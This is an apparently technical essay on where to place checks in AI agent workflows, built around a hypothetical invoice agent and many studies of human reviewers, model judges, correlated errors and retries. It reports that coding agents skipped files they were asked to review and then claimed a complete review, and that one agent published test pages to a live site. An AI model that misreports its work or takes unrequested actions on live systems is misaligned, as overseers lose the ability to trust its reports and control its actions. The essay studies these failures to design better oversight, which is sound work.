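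With p = 0.95, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, 90.25% of attempts produce a correct output that passes the check, and 1% produce a wrong output that passes. About 98.9% of accepted outputs are therefore correct. Over the 20 steps of the hypothetical invoice agent, checking raises the chance of an error-free run from 36% to about 80%, with an average of 1.10 attempts per step.

The check multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − f)/(1 − d). Here that factor is 4.75, which raises the odds from 19:1 to about 90:1. If the false rejection rate equals the catch rate, the factor is 1 and the check discards work without improving the odds. The next table keeps p at 0.95 and d at 0.8 and varies only f.

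| False rejection rate | Accepted outputs that are right | Faultless 20-step runs | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 80% | 1.10 |
| 25% | 98.6% | 76% | 1.38 |
| 50% | 97.9% | 66% | 2.06 |
| 80% | 95.0% | 36% | 5.00 |

A check with the error rates of the judge in *PROBE* would need nearly four attempts per step, and about 69% of runs would be faultless. It would catch more errors than the check in the first row, but fewer runs would be faultless and each step would take more than three times as many attempts.

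False rejections are even more burdensome if each one goes to a person. With f = 0.05, the check would interrupt 64% of the invoices that the agent would otherwise have processed correctly (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). At the false rejection rate of 0.4% that Anthropic measured, it would interrupt about 8%. Retrying the step first avoids most of these interruptions. With a limit of three attempts per step and the figures in the first row, only about 1.3% of invoices would reach the limit.

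This assumes that errors are independent between attempts and that p, d and f stay the same. If the agent picks the same wrong order every time and a model judge's verdicts vary at random, retrying can do harm. With a catch rate of 80%, the wrong order has a 49% chance of getting through in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). If the agent repeats a rejected answer, the harness should therefore escalate instead of retrying.

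### How well people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

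The second study tested different summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable.

The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one built around such a list. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference. Their published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small gain came entirely from people rejecting two fewer right answers. People found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared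 with 3.6 for the ordinary display.

These participants knew they were judging correctness, could search the web and spent nearly four minutes on each answer, so someone working through a queue of invoices would probably do worse.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed the automated checks. When the code contained a defect the checks did not detect, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. A reviewer who sees that an invoice has passed every automated check may be similarly reassured.

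Most measurements of automated checks use human verdicts as the standard, but those verdicts also contain errors. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 agent runs that human annotators had marked as successful and disagreed with them on eight.

### Approving without reading

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests are harmless, so this rate does not prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the model judge blocked 89%. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

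Anthropic published these results to justify making the judge the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve almost anything in such conditions, but not a reliable estimate of how often they would do so when protecting their own systems.

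*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

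Asking people less often may not be enough to make them more careful. Ting Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds over each. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to review the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions.

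A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter, and people may have welcomed some of these actions. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport about a flight, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

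### Which actions to hold for approval

Suppose an action has probability q of being wrong, and a wrong action causes a loss L. If a reviewer catches a share d of such errors, requiring approval saves qdL on average. Approval is worthwhile when this saving exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. With an invented error rate of 1% and the 54% catch rate from the third aquarium-team study, reviewing an action that could lose £10,000 saves £54 on average, while reviewing one that could lose £50 saves 27p. If the company can easily reverse an action, L is only the cost of undoing it.

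Claude Code follows a similar principle. The agent may read and search files without a check, and may edit files inside the project because developers can review and reverse those changes. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the model judge. Anthropic does not consider the judge a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

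The hypothetical invoice agent could therefore search for orders and draft letters freely. A person would approve the first payment to a new account, any payment above a set amount and any change to a supplier's details. The harness has to hold each of these actions until the person replies and treat silence as a refusal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes failures in which agents completed consequential actions without pausing, or faster than anyone could react.

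Designers can also change what they ask people to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan or a batch of related actions, and others that let the user edit an action before approving it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. However, approving a plan to pay an invoice does not settle what to do if the bank details turn out to be new.

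A request to approve a payment to a supplier's new account should show the amount, the old and new accounts, and how the invoice differs from the order, rather than the command the agent would run. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends also showing whether the user could reverse the action. The reviewer should then call the supplier at the number in the company's records, because the number on a fraudulent invoice may belong to the fraudster.

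## Where in a run to place the checks

A check can run before the work starts, between steps, just before an action takes effect, or after the agent has finished. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), checking a whole plan in advance requires a complete plan, checking each action as it comes up cannot cover actions the agent has not chosen yet, and checking the record after the run comes too late to prevent harm.

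### Before the run

When developers define the possible routes through a system in advance, a program can check those routes without calling a model. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for workflows built with four common frameworks. The program extracts the workflow from the framework as a graph, in which the nodes are steps and the edges are the permitted moves between them. It labels each node by type, such as a tool, a model call, a branching point or a human review.

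The program then runs six tests. Three check for places where a run could get stuck: an exit it can never reach, a step with nothing after it, or a loop with no way out. Two check for wrongly labelled branches and for tool steps with no tool specified. The last checks for human review. The simple version checks only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. A stricter version takes a list of sensitive tools, removes every human step from the graph and searches from the start. If the search can still reach a sensitive tool, such as one that deletes records, some route to that tool avoids review, and the program reports that route.

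Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows themselves, some with deliberate faults, and the program found structural faults in five. In one, an agent sorted emails and drafted replies, but nothing connected the drafts for normal-priority emails to the step that sent them. In another, brainstorming agents took turns for ever. Ten workflows had no step for a person, which matters only if the job needs one. The reported precision of 0.75, with one false alarm, implies that the researchers counted only three of the ten as clear violations and six as arguable. Because some of the faults were deliberate, these numbers do not measure how common such faults are in practice.

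The program can also test rules about the order of events. It found a missing human review that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not revealed. Such rules need careful wording. One published example requires an approval after each software deployment and before the next. Under the paper's definition, a workflow with one deployment and no approval would pass. The stricter human-review test is safer for payments because it requires the review to come first.

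In one of the frameworks, the program recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called "manager approval". The program also treats every branch as possible, which can cause false alarms. It can do little for an agent that chooses its own steps, because that agent's graph is mostly a loop between the model and its tools.

An agent of that kind can still write a plan for the harness to check. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, tested this on 32 feature requests in five open-source projects. The agent wrote a specification, a plan and a task list before it wrote any code. In the version with checks, a read-only search before each stage collected relevant files and conventions. A check after each stage looked for problems, such as a plan that named nonexistent files.

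A model judge rated the resulting code 3.51 out of 5 without the search or the checks, 3.53 with the search alone, 3.57 with the checks alone and 3.66 with both. Adding both raised the average time from 24 to 37 minutes. In blind comparisons on six tasks, however, people preferred the version without the additions in 19 votes and the version with them in 8, with 33 ties. On a separate set of 300 programming problems, an agent that skipped the planning documents solved 56.5% without the additions and 58.2% with them, or about five more problems. Checking plans may well prevent some wasted work, but this study gives only weak evidence that it produces better code.

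### Between steps

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured what happens to a false figure as it moves down a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never sees the filings.

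In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing could find this error by comparing two numbers. The analyst then uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3%. To check that percentage, somebody has to find the costs for both years and repeat the calculation. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report because it contains no contradictions.

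Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures into the researcher agent's answers to 140 financial questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Without access to the filings, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 72% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 51% in the final report. Some of this drop may have occurred because later agents left out false figures, so they weren't in the report for a judge to find. The strongest of five models identified 87% in the researcher's output. Models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong amounts, because an amount can be wrong by a fifth and still look plausible.

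The main experiment compared three arrangements, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for every agent. The check was ordinary code that compared each number with reference values. It marked wrong figures at the handoffs and passed a correction to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
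| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar say that this design isolates the timing of the check, but the end check also differed in that it could only detect errors, not get them corrected. The report was therefore the same with or without it, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% can only be variation between runs. The experiment shows how much checks at the handoffs can achieve, but not how well an end check would do if it could send the report back.

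The quality ratings need the same caution. They differ by 0.28 between the first two arrangements, although neither changed the report, so the fall from 4.44 to 3.93 is probably overstated. Compared with no check at all, the fall is only 0.23. The rater also scored consistency without knowing the true figures, so a smooth report built on a false number could score well. Part of the fall is probably real, because in 87 of the 266 cases where the checks rejected a figure, the next agent dropped it without putting in the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Only one of the 266 rejections was a mistake.

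The first check caught 75.4% of the false figures, the second caught 51.7% and the third caught 10.7%. All three together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of the prose, and that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. However, these rates appear to be shares of all 346 false figures, many of which had already disappeared when the later checks ran. About 243 were still in the analyst's text, and the second check caught 179 of them, or 74%.

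The second check also did more than the combined rate suggests. The first check had missed only 85 false figures, so it had already marked at least 158 of the 243 in the analyst's text. The analyst may have repeated some of those only to say that they were wrong, but the first check still might not be enough on its own. It would be safer for the harness to replace a wrong figure than to attach a note and rely on the next agent to act on it.

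The result also depends on favourable conditions. The agents used small models that are now old, and every error was a number inserted into a straight chain of agents. The test included no errors below 5%, some of which might fall within the check's 2% tolerance. Most importantly, the check had reference values, which a company often lacks for a new document. Singh and Pawar also did not test passing figures on in fixed fields, which might prevent much of the problem. In the hypothetical invoice system, the total stays in its own field from the reader to the payer, so no agent has to extract it from a paragraph.

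Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) set a different order of priority in *Sherlock*. They inserted faults into individual steps of more than 100 reasoning, mathematics and programming workflows and measured the effect on the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable. With a limited budget, Ro and colleagues would therefore prioritize checking the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs.

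Singh and Pawar put every error at the start and looked for the point where a check could still catch it, while Ro and colleagues looked for the point where a new error would do the most harm. The results are compatible because an early check cannot catch a mistake an agent makes in the last step.

Ro and colleagues also reduced the delay by letting later steps begin while a check was still running. If the check substantially changed the output, the system repeated the affected steps. This shortened runs by up to 48.7%, but it suits only steps that the system can repeat, so a payment, for example, has to wait for the check to finish.

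### How many steps between checks

Cost also affects how often to check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the best interval for a simple case, in which the check is perfect, costs the same however many steps it covers, and sends the agent back to the last check if it finds an error. Let p be the probability that a step is right and c the cost of a check as a multiple of the cost of a step. With a check after every k steps, the average cost per completed step is

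(1 + c/k) / pᵏ.

When checks are cheap and errors are rare, the lowest cost comes at approximately

k = √(c / −ln p).

Suppose that each of the hypothetical invoice agent's 20 steps has p = 0.95 and that a check takes as much work as a step. On average, the whole run would take as much work as 42 steps with a check after every step, 31 with a check after every four steps, and 59 with a single check at the end. If a check took a tenth as much work as a step, which is realistic for checks done by ordinary code, checking after every step would take the least work.

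The formula treats all steps alike and assumes that a check works equally well wherever it runs. A designer can use it for a stretch of work where the source documents stay available and every step can be repeated, but it doesn't cover payments.

Frequent checks can also disturb the work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), ordinary checks on each step of a coding agent barely changed the order in which it explored, repaired and tested. But when the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposed actions and had instructions to offer varied alternatives, it moved from exploring to repairing at different times and solved fewer problems than an agent with no verifier.

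### Before an action takes effect

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes clean failures, where the system refuses an action or the action has no effect, from silent failures, where the action takes effect but produces the wrong result. A check placed just before the action turns some silent failures into clean ones, which the agent or a person can then handle.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the benefit on 50 simulated airline service tasks. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks airline policy, such as cancelling a booking that does not qualify for cancellation. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did the tasks, 78% of its failures left wrong data behind without any error message. The researchers added four rules in ordinary code that examined each proposed change and the current records before allowing it.

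The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the rule on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another rule was right only 5% of the time. A company should therefore measure each rule separately, because the overall success rate can rise even when one rule mostly blocks correct work.

On tasks where a rule blocked an action, the agent succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 14% without the rules, so it still failed most of them. The newer GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the rules, although the researchers ran that test only once. The extra checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. The hypothetical company might therefore do best to build the limits into its payment tool.

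Reddy and colleagues' harness lets an action through if the code for a check crashes. That avoids blocking correct work in a benchmark, but if a payment check crashes, the system should hold the payment.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that uses code and a judge to check each change to the records before the agent makes it. If the judge objects twice, the agent has to reply to the user instead of trying again. The system also runs a check before the agent hands a case to a person. If the problem is unsolved and required steps remain, the check sends the agent back once to complete them. A similar check could stop the invoice agent from passing every slightly awkward invoice to a person.

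### At the end

An end check that can send work back may be much more useful than the one Singh and Pawar tested. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work, across seven recent models. Some were instructions at the start to test the work by running it. Others were reminders during the work, or requests to recheck the result when the agent tried to finish. A final group used a separate model, called the critic, to examine the finished work and return its findings for the agent to act on.

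The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved, and the cost relative to an agent with no added checking. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). Each range covers the different versions of a method.

| Method | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
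| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Agent rechecks at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | up to 1.76× | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.56× |
| Separate critic at the end | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The harness did not enforce the instructions or reminders, so the agent could ignore them. After a reminder that followed an edit, agents ran a recognisable test within two turns 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. In the most expensive rechecks, the harness sent the agent a message saying that an automated test had found the task incomplete, whether or not anything was wrong. The agent then often worked for another dozen or more steps.

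The benefit varied widely between models. The critic raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's score by 14 to 21 points on SWE-bench Verified, but six of the eight methods that asked this model to recheck its own work lowered its score on Terminal-Bench. With the critic, Qwen3.7-Max gained 11 to 19 points on Terminal-Bench, while its score on SWE-bench Verified changed by −1 to +5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.5 gained from every method, and GLM-5.2 gained most from being told that its work was incomplete. Each model attempted only about 30 tasks per benchmark, three times each, so these figures are uncertain, more so than the averages over seven models.

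The critic was a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started with an empty context and could run the agent's work but not change it. In one task, the agent, MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a pattern that found dates in lines containing an internet address. Its pattern worked only when the date came after the address, and it had tested only examples in that order. The critic tried a line with the date first, the pattern failed, and the agent corrected it.

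Showing the critic the agent's whole record raised the cost of the review by between 29% and 43% without consistently improving results. A second round of review raised the average score on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.6%, and the cost per attempt from $0.47 to $0.61. A critic can still make the same mistakes as the agent.

Testing can also damage the finished work. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a website. When the harness prompted it to recheck its work, it published test pages to the real site, left them there and failed the task. The hypothetical invoice agent should never test its payment file by sending it to the live bank system.

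### Why the studies seem to disagree

Singh and Pawar found almost no benefit from checking at the end of a run, while Zhang and colleagues got their best results there. The main reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues' agents received the findings and repaired their work, whereas nobody could act on the findings of Singh and Pawar's end check.

The evidence available at the end also differed between programming and financial reporting. A critic can still run a finished program and compare its behaviour with the original request, but a finished financial report contains only the writer's version of the figures and may omit some of the numbers behind it.

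Zhang and colleagues varied both the timing of the checks and who did the checking. They reminded the agent to check its own work during the run, and used a separate critic only for the review at the end. Their results suggest that a separate critic is better than self-checking. The study did not test a critic between steps, so it cannot show that a late review is better than an early one.

### A placement rule for the invoice agent

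Together, these studies support checking a fact while its source is at hand and again before any payment. The table applies this rule to the hypothetical invoice agent.

| When | What to check | Compare with | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system goes live, and after every change to the workflow | No route to an exceptional payment avoids a person | The workflow graph | Keep the old version |
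| After step 5 | Supplier, amounts and bank details | The invoice | Read it again, then ask a person |
| After step 6 | Choice of purchase order | The invoice and the list of open orders | Ask a person |
| Before step 16 | Account, amount, any required approval and no earlier payment | The supplier list, order, approval record and payment records | Hold the payment |
| After step 20 | Scheduled payment and letter to the supplier | The bank's system | Alert a person |

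The first check needs some preparation because the earlier rules require human approval only for certain payments, such as the first one to a new account. Agentproof treats every branch as possible, so it would report the ordinary route to payment as unreviewed. The company could create a separate tool for exceptional payments and require a human step on every route to that tool. The ordinary payment tool would then have to reject payments to new accounts and payments above the limit.

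The wrong order at step 6 shows why the second check matters. Right after that step, the module still has the invoice and the list of open orders, and code can detect that the supplier has two open orders. The comparer then reduces both documents to a list of differences, and the decider reduces that list to the word "pay", so nobody could find the mistake from the final output alone.

The check before step 16 should therefore use the original records rather than the earlier modules' conclusions. It must also run immediately before the payment, because the records may have changed since step 5. Another run may have paid the same invoice, or a colleague may have reported the supplier's mailbox as stolen. The check after step 20 comes too late to stop the agent from scheduling a wrong payment, but the company may still be able to cancel it before the bank sends the money.

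## When the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent

Several checks in a row make errors very rare only if they miss different errors. If one check stops 80% of wrong outputs and a second stops 80% of the rest, together they stop 96%. But if both tend to fail on the same cases, and the second misses 60% of what got past the first, together they stop only 88%.

Voting has a similar limit. Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent gets 95% of its steps right. On 1% of steps, every copy of the model misreads the document in the same way, and on the other 4% the errors are random. With enough votes, the random errors disappear, and the share of faultless 20-step runs rises from 36% to about 82% (0.99²⁰). More votes or retries cannot raise it further, because every copy gives the same wrong answer on the remaining 1% of steps. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As the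 number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

A German supplier might write €1.250 for one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. If the model reads the point as a decimal point, it gets €1.25, and another copy of the model will probably make the same mistake. Code that adds up the invoice lines won't detect the error, because every amount is wrong by the same factor.

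### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers tried a form of voting on ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promise of very high reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

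Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

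If program i fails with probability pᵢ and all failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ), and the probability that exactly one fails is P₁ = P₀·∑pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Two or more therefore fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the measured failure rates imply that two or more programs would fail on about 127 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and they rejected the assumption that failures were independent.

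Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Each of the common faults that the researchers first examined appeared in programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and some of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults and that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that those experiments had never tested independence. A NASA-led group had tested it on 20 other programs, developed by a process close to the critics' own, and had also rejected it.

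Voting still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a group of three voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on about one input per million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, although they came from different products or used different languages. The agents had often calculated the circle through three points when the specification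 required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs can outvote. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and no group failed on more than 419. This suggests that voting removed most of the isolated mistakes and left one mistake that many of the programs shared.

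### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Researchers can measure shared errors in language models on thousands of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on questions with three wrong options, the two models chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

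Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures partly reflect the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how attractive each wrong option is. If one wrong option is very attractive, two unrelated models will often both choose it. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that they are similar, but a vote between them still fails to catch the error.

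Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. Their measure is

κ = (A − E)/(1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has four options. They would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so E is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. A value of zero would mean no more agreement than chance. Goel and colleagues also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, where these are available. Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

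They then asked nine models to judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Real differences in accuracy explained part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

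Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar bias. A model acting as judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. A company should expect this bias if it uses a cheap model as its agent and a larger one from the same family as the checker.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Both studies used models that are now old, but later work has found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but counting votes could not show which one.

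A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a very large panel is worth only about two judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority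 only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed.

More recent models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
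|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models (the two rows above) and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A majority vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did hardly better than the best of them alone, which scored about 93%. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among the three Gemini models, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40.

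Adding the five small models to the six leading ones more than doubled the effective number of judges and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of three judges from different companies was still slightly more accurate. Weak models contribute independent votes partly because they make many mistakes of their own. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. With so few pairs, none of these small differences is certain.

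The important measure of a checker is how often it fails when the agent has already failed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. If an agent's errors and its checker's errors overlapped to the same extent, a checker that was right 92% of the time overall would catch only about 40% of the agent's mistakes.

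Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent gets 95% of steps right, and the checker catches 92% of errors and rejects 8% of right outputs. By the formula for the accuracy of accepted outputs, about 91% of 20-step runs are then faultless. If the checker instead catches 40% of errors and rejects 3% of right outputs, the share falls to about 53%. Hossain and colleagues compared judges only with each other, so a company would have to measure how often its own agent and checker make the same mistakes.

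### Retrying until something passes

A system that makes repeated attempts needs only one right answer that passes the check, which seems to avoid the problem of voting, but every attempt also raises the chance of meeting a wrong answer that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines this problem in imperfect checks such as unit tests (small programs that test parts of a larger one) and model judges, which let some wrong answers through.

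Suppose an agent reads a certain type of invoice correctly only 5% of the time. A check accepts every correct answer and rejects 80% of wrong ones. The agent tries again after each rejection until an answer passes. If it reaches its limit on attempts first, a person takes over.

| Limit on attempts | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
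| 3 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | 19% | 74% | 6% |
| None | 21% | 79% | 0% |

However many attempts the agent makes, 79% of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts only reduce the number of invoices that reach a person. If a wrong payment costs more than a right one saves, each extra attempt makes the company worse off. The same check would work well on easy invoices, but those rarely need a second attempt. A low limit on attempts is therefore useful even when retries are cheap.

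A stricter check would let fewer wrong answers through, but letting an agent write it can create a new shared error. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested whether agents can write checks from the same information they would use to do the task. In all 36 configurations, the checks were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections the researchers analysed came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Some agents had added a requirement that the task did not contain, then tested the check only on solutions that met it, so the test confirmed their misunderstanding.

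### Asking the model to check itself

A model that reviews its own answer is the extreme case of a checker that shares the agent's errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports that an early study, by Huang and colleagues in 2024, found that models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Wang and colleagues add that self-correction can make reasoning worse, but that it helped in studies where the model received feedback or answered separate questions about its claims.

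Newer agents can do better, as Zhang and colleagues found when they asked recent coding models to recheck their work. This is consistent with the early findings, because a coding agent can run its program to see whether it fails, which gives it outside feedback that a model rereading its own argument lacks.

Agents also give unreliable accounts of their own checks. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In another experiment, researchers planted faults in the tools that agents used. The agents reported the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The harness should therefore keep its own record of which files the agent opened, rather than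 rely on the agent's statement that it checked everything.

### Passing the check without doing the task

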